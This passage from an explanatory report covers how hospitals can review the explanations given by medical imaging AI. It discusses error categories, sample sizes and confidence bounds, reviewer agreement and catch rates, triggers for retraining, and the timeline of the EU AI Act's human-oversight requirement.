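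In *RadPRISM* (2026), readers of chest X-rays judged each concept's label separately from the heatmap showing its location. Labels for feeding tubes were wrong in 21.0% of cases from a public collection and 26.3% from an internal one, compared with 3.0% and 1.1% for central venous lines. The form also allowed for missing feedback, so readers didn't have to guess when they couldn't tell. Missing feedback made up 5.1% of the judgements about the heart in the public collection.

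For an explanation built on a detector or segmenter, a review form could cover four kinds of error.

| Error | How the reviewer checks for it |
|---|---|
| Missed or invented object | Lists the relevant objects before seeing the system's output, then compares |
| Wrong boundary | Rates the outline as correct, partly correct or wrong |
| Wrong name | Chooses a name from the system's vocabulary before seeing the system's choice |
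| Wrong reason | Judges whether the named evidence supports the diagnosis |

Listing the objects first takes longer, but a reviewer who starts from the system's boxes is likely to overlook whatever has no box.

The last row covers only medical logic, not whether the classifier relied on the evidence. Questionnaires often fail to separate the two. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions about how closely a heatmap matches the clinician's own judgement. These questions measure plausibility. To check faithfulness, the hospital or developer would have to run a deletion test on the same cases.

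*Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* calls for versioned audit logs and incident review. The log should record the detector and classifier versions, the confidence threshold, the explanation shown to the clinician, and the clinician's decision. Otherwise, reviewers may be unable to reproduce an error after an update.

### How many explanations to review

If a random sample of n explanations contains no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

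(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 reviews, the bound p is 1.0%. It rises to 1.6% if they find one error and to 2.6% if they find three. A sample of 20, as in the breast imaging study, can't rule out an error rate of 14% even if every case is correct.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of cases contributes about 15 of the 300 reviews, and finding no errors in 15 reviews gives a bound of 18%. Patients with dark skin, who were underrepresented in the German melanoma study, could easily be such a group. FHIBE's smallest groups have the same problem.

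Bounding the small group's error rate at 1% takes about 300 reviews from that group, which would require a random sample of about 6,000 because the group makes up 5% of cases. Sampling each group separately and weighting the results by the group's share of cases takes fewer reviews. If reviewers find errors in 1% of the large group's explanations and 8% of the small group's, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%.

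These bounds assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch a share c of errors, they observe a rate of c × p, where p is the true error rate, so the bound has to be divided by c. With a catch rate of 60%, the overall bound rises from 1.0% to 1.7%, and the small group's bound from 18% to 30%. The catch rate has to be estimated with a test that uses planted errors, and it is uncertain too. If it were actually 45%, the overall bound would be 2.2%.

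Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors to fix. Suppose a system produces 10,000 explanations a month. It is uncertain about 1,000 of them and confident about the other 9,000, and 10% of the uncertain ones and 1% of the confident ones are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about 6 errors, while a sample of 300 uncertain explanations would contain about 30. But using only uncertain explanations would put the error rate at 10%, when the true rate is 1.9%. It would also miss the errors in confident explanations, which are nearly half of the total and perhaps the most likely to mislead a clinician. A hospital could review 150 uncertain and 150 confident explanations and weight the results, as it would for groups of patients.

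### When reviewers disagree

Some explanations should go to two reviewers who work independently. Suppose both review the same 300 explanations, each flags 15 as wrong, and they flag 9 in common. They agree on 288 of the 300, or 96%. That sounds impressive, but two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.58.

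Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which the pathology study used for its four readers, extends the measure to more than two readers.

The overlap between two reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how many errors they miss. Each reviewer flagged 15 errors, and 9 of these were the same. The first reviewer therefore caught 9 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If all the flags are correct and the reviewers miss errors independently, there are about 15/0.6 = 25 errors in total. Together they found 21, so both missed about four.

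The true number is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. In an extreme case from *NeuroQA* (2026), two clinicians answering questions about brain scans both scored 28.6% on the reasoning questions and gave the same wrong answers. The reference answers came from software measurements that nobody can reproduce by eye. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially about details the image doesn't clearly show.

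A reference standard can be one person's opinion. In *CheXthought* (2026), between 2 and 36 radiologists read each chest X-ray. The paper reports their agreement with one another separately from their agreement with the original hospital report, which came from a single reader and may be wrong.

Reviewers will probably disagree most about reasons. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues used a Dice score to compare the features that different clinicians chose for the same image. Two clinicians who each choose two features and share one would score 0.5. The average was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the AI. If one reviewer marks the AI's reason as wrong, another expert might well accept it. A third reviewer can settle such cases, but the hospital should also keep the original votes. Frequent disagreement about one feature may mean that its definition is unclear,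 which retraining the model on the same labels would not fix.

### What triggers retraining or withdrawal

A hospital should decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 2% and reviews 300 random explanations a month, so it expects about six errors. It could investigate whenever reviewers find 11 or more. If the true rate stays at 2%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, and at least once a year in about 40% of years. If the rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has about a 65% chance of detecting the change in the first month and about an 88% chance of detecting it within two.

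Because false alarms are fairly common, reaching the limit should trigger an investigation and a larger sample, not automatic withdrawal. For some serious errors, such as a detector that stops returning boxes after an update, one case should be enough to suspend the explanations. The hospital also needs a separate limit for each important group and concept. More limits mean more false alarms, so each has to require somewhat stronger evidence than if it were the only one.

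The remedy depends partly on the type of error. If a new scanner has made the outlines less accurate, the developer can retrain the segmenter on images from that scanner. If the outlines are accurate but the names are often wrong, the hospital could hide the names until the developer has fixed them. If errors began with a software update, returning to the previous version is quicker than retraining.

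After retraining, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the current system. The developer should rerun the old cases to see which errors disappeared and which are new, and the hospital should then draw a fresh sample. Testing only the corrected cases would miss new faults, such as the false detections that appeared when Zhaksylyk and colleagues fine-tuned SAM 3 on aerial photographs.

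### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

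Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence from tests with people that oversight works, and it sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Other parts of the Act require providers to test their systems, document which oversight measures are needed and monitor performance after sale. A provider could follow these rules without measuring how many wrong outputs the overseers notice. Giving a doctor a button to reject an explanation doesn't show that the doctor will recognise when to use it.

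The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the requirements on high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex I includes medical devices, so the later date would normally apply to a diagnostic system like the one for melanoma.

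The Annex III requirements were originally due on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. The amendment also revises the requirements for monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

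One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Under the Act, a system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore do not yet have a harmonised standard for testing human oversight.
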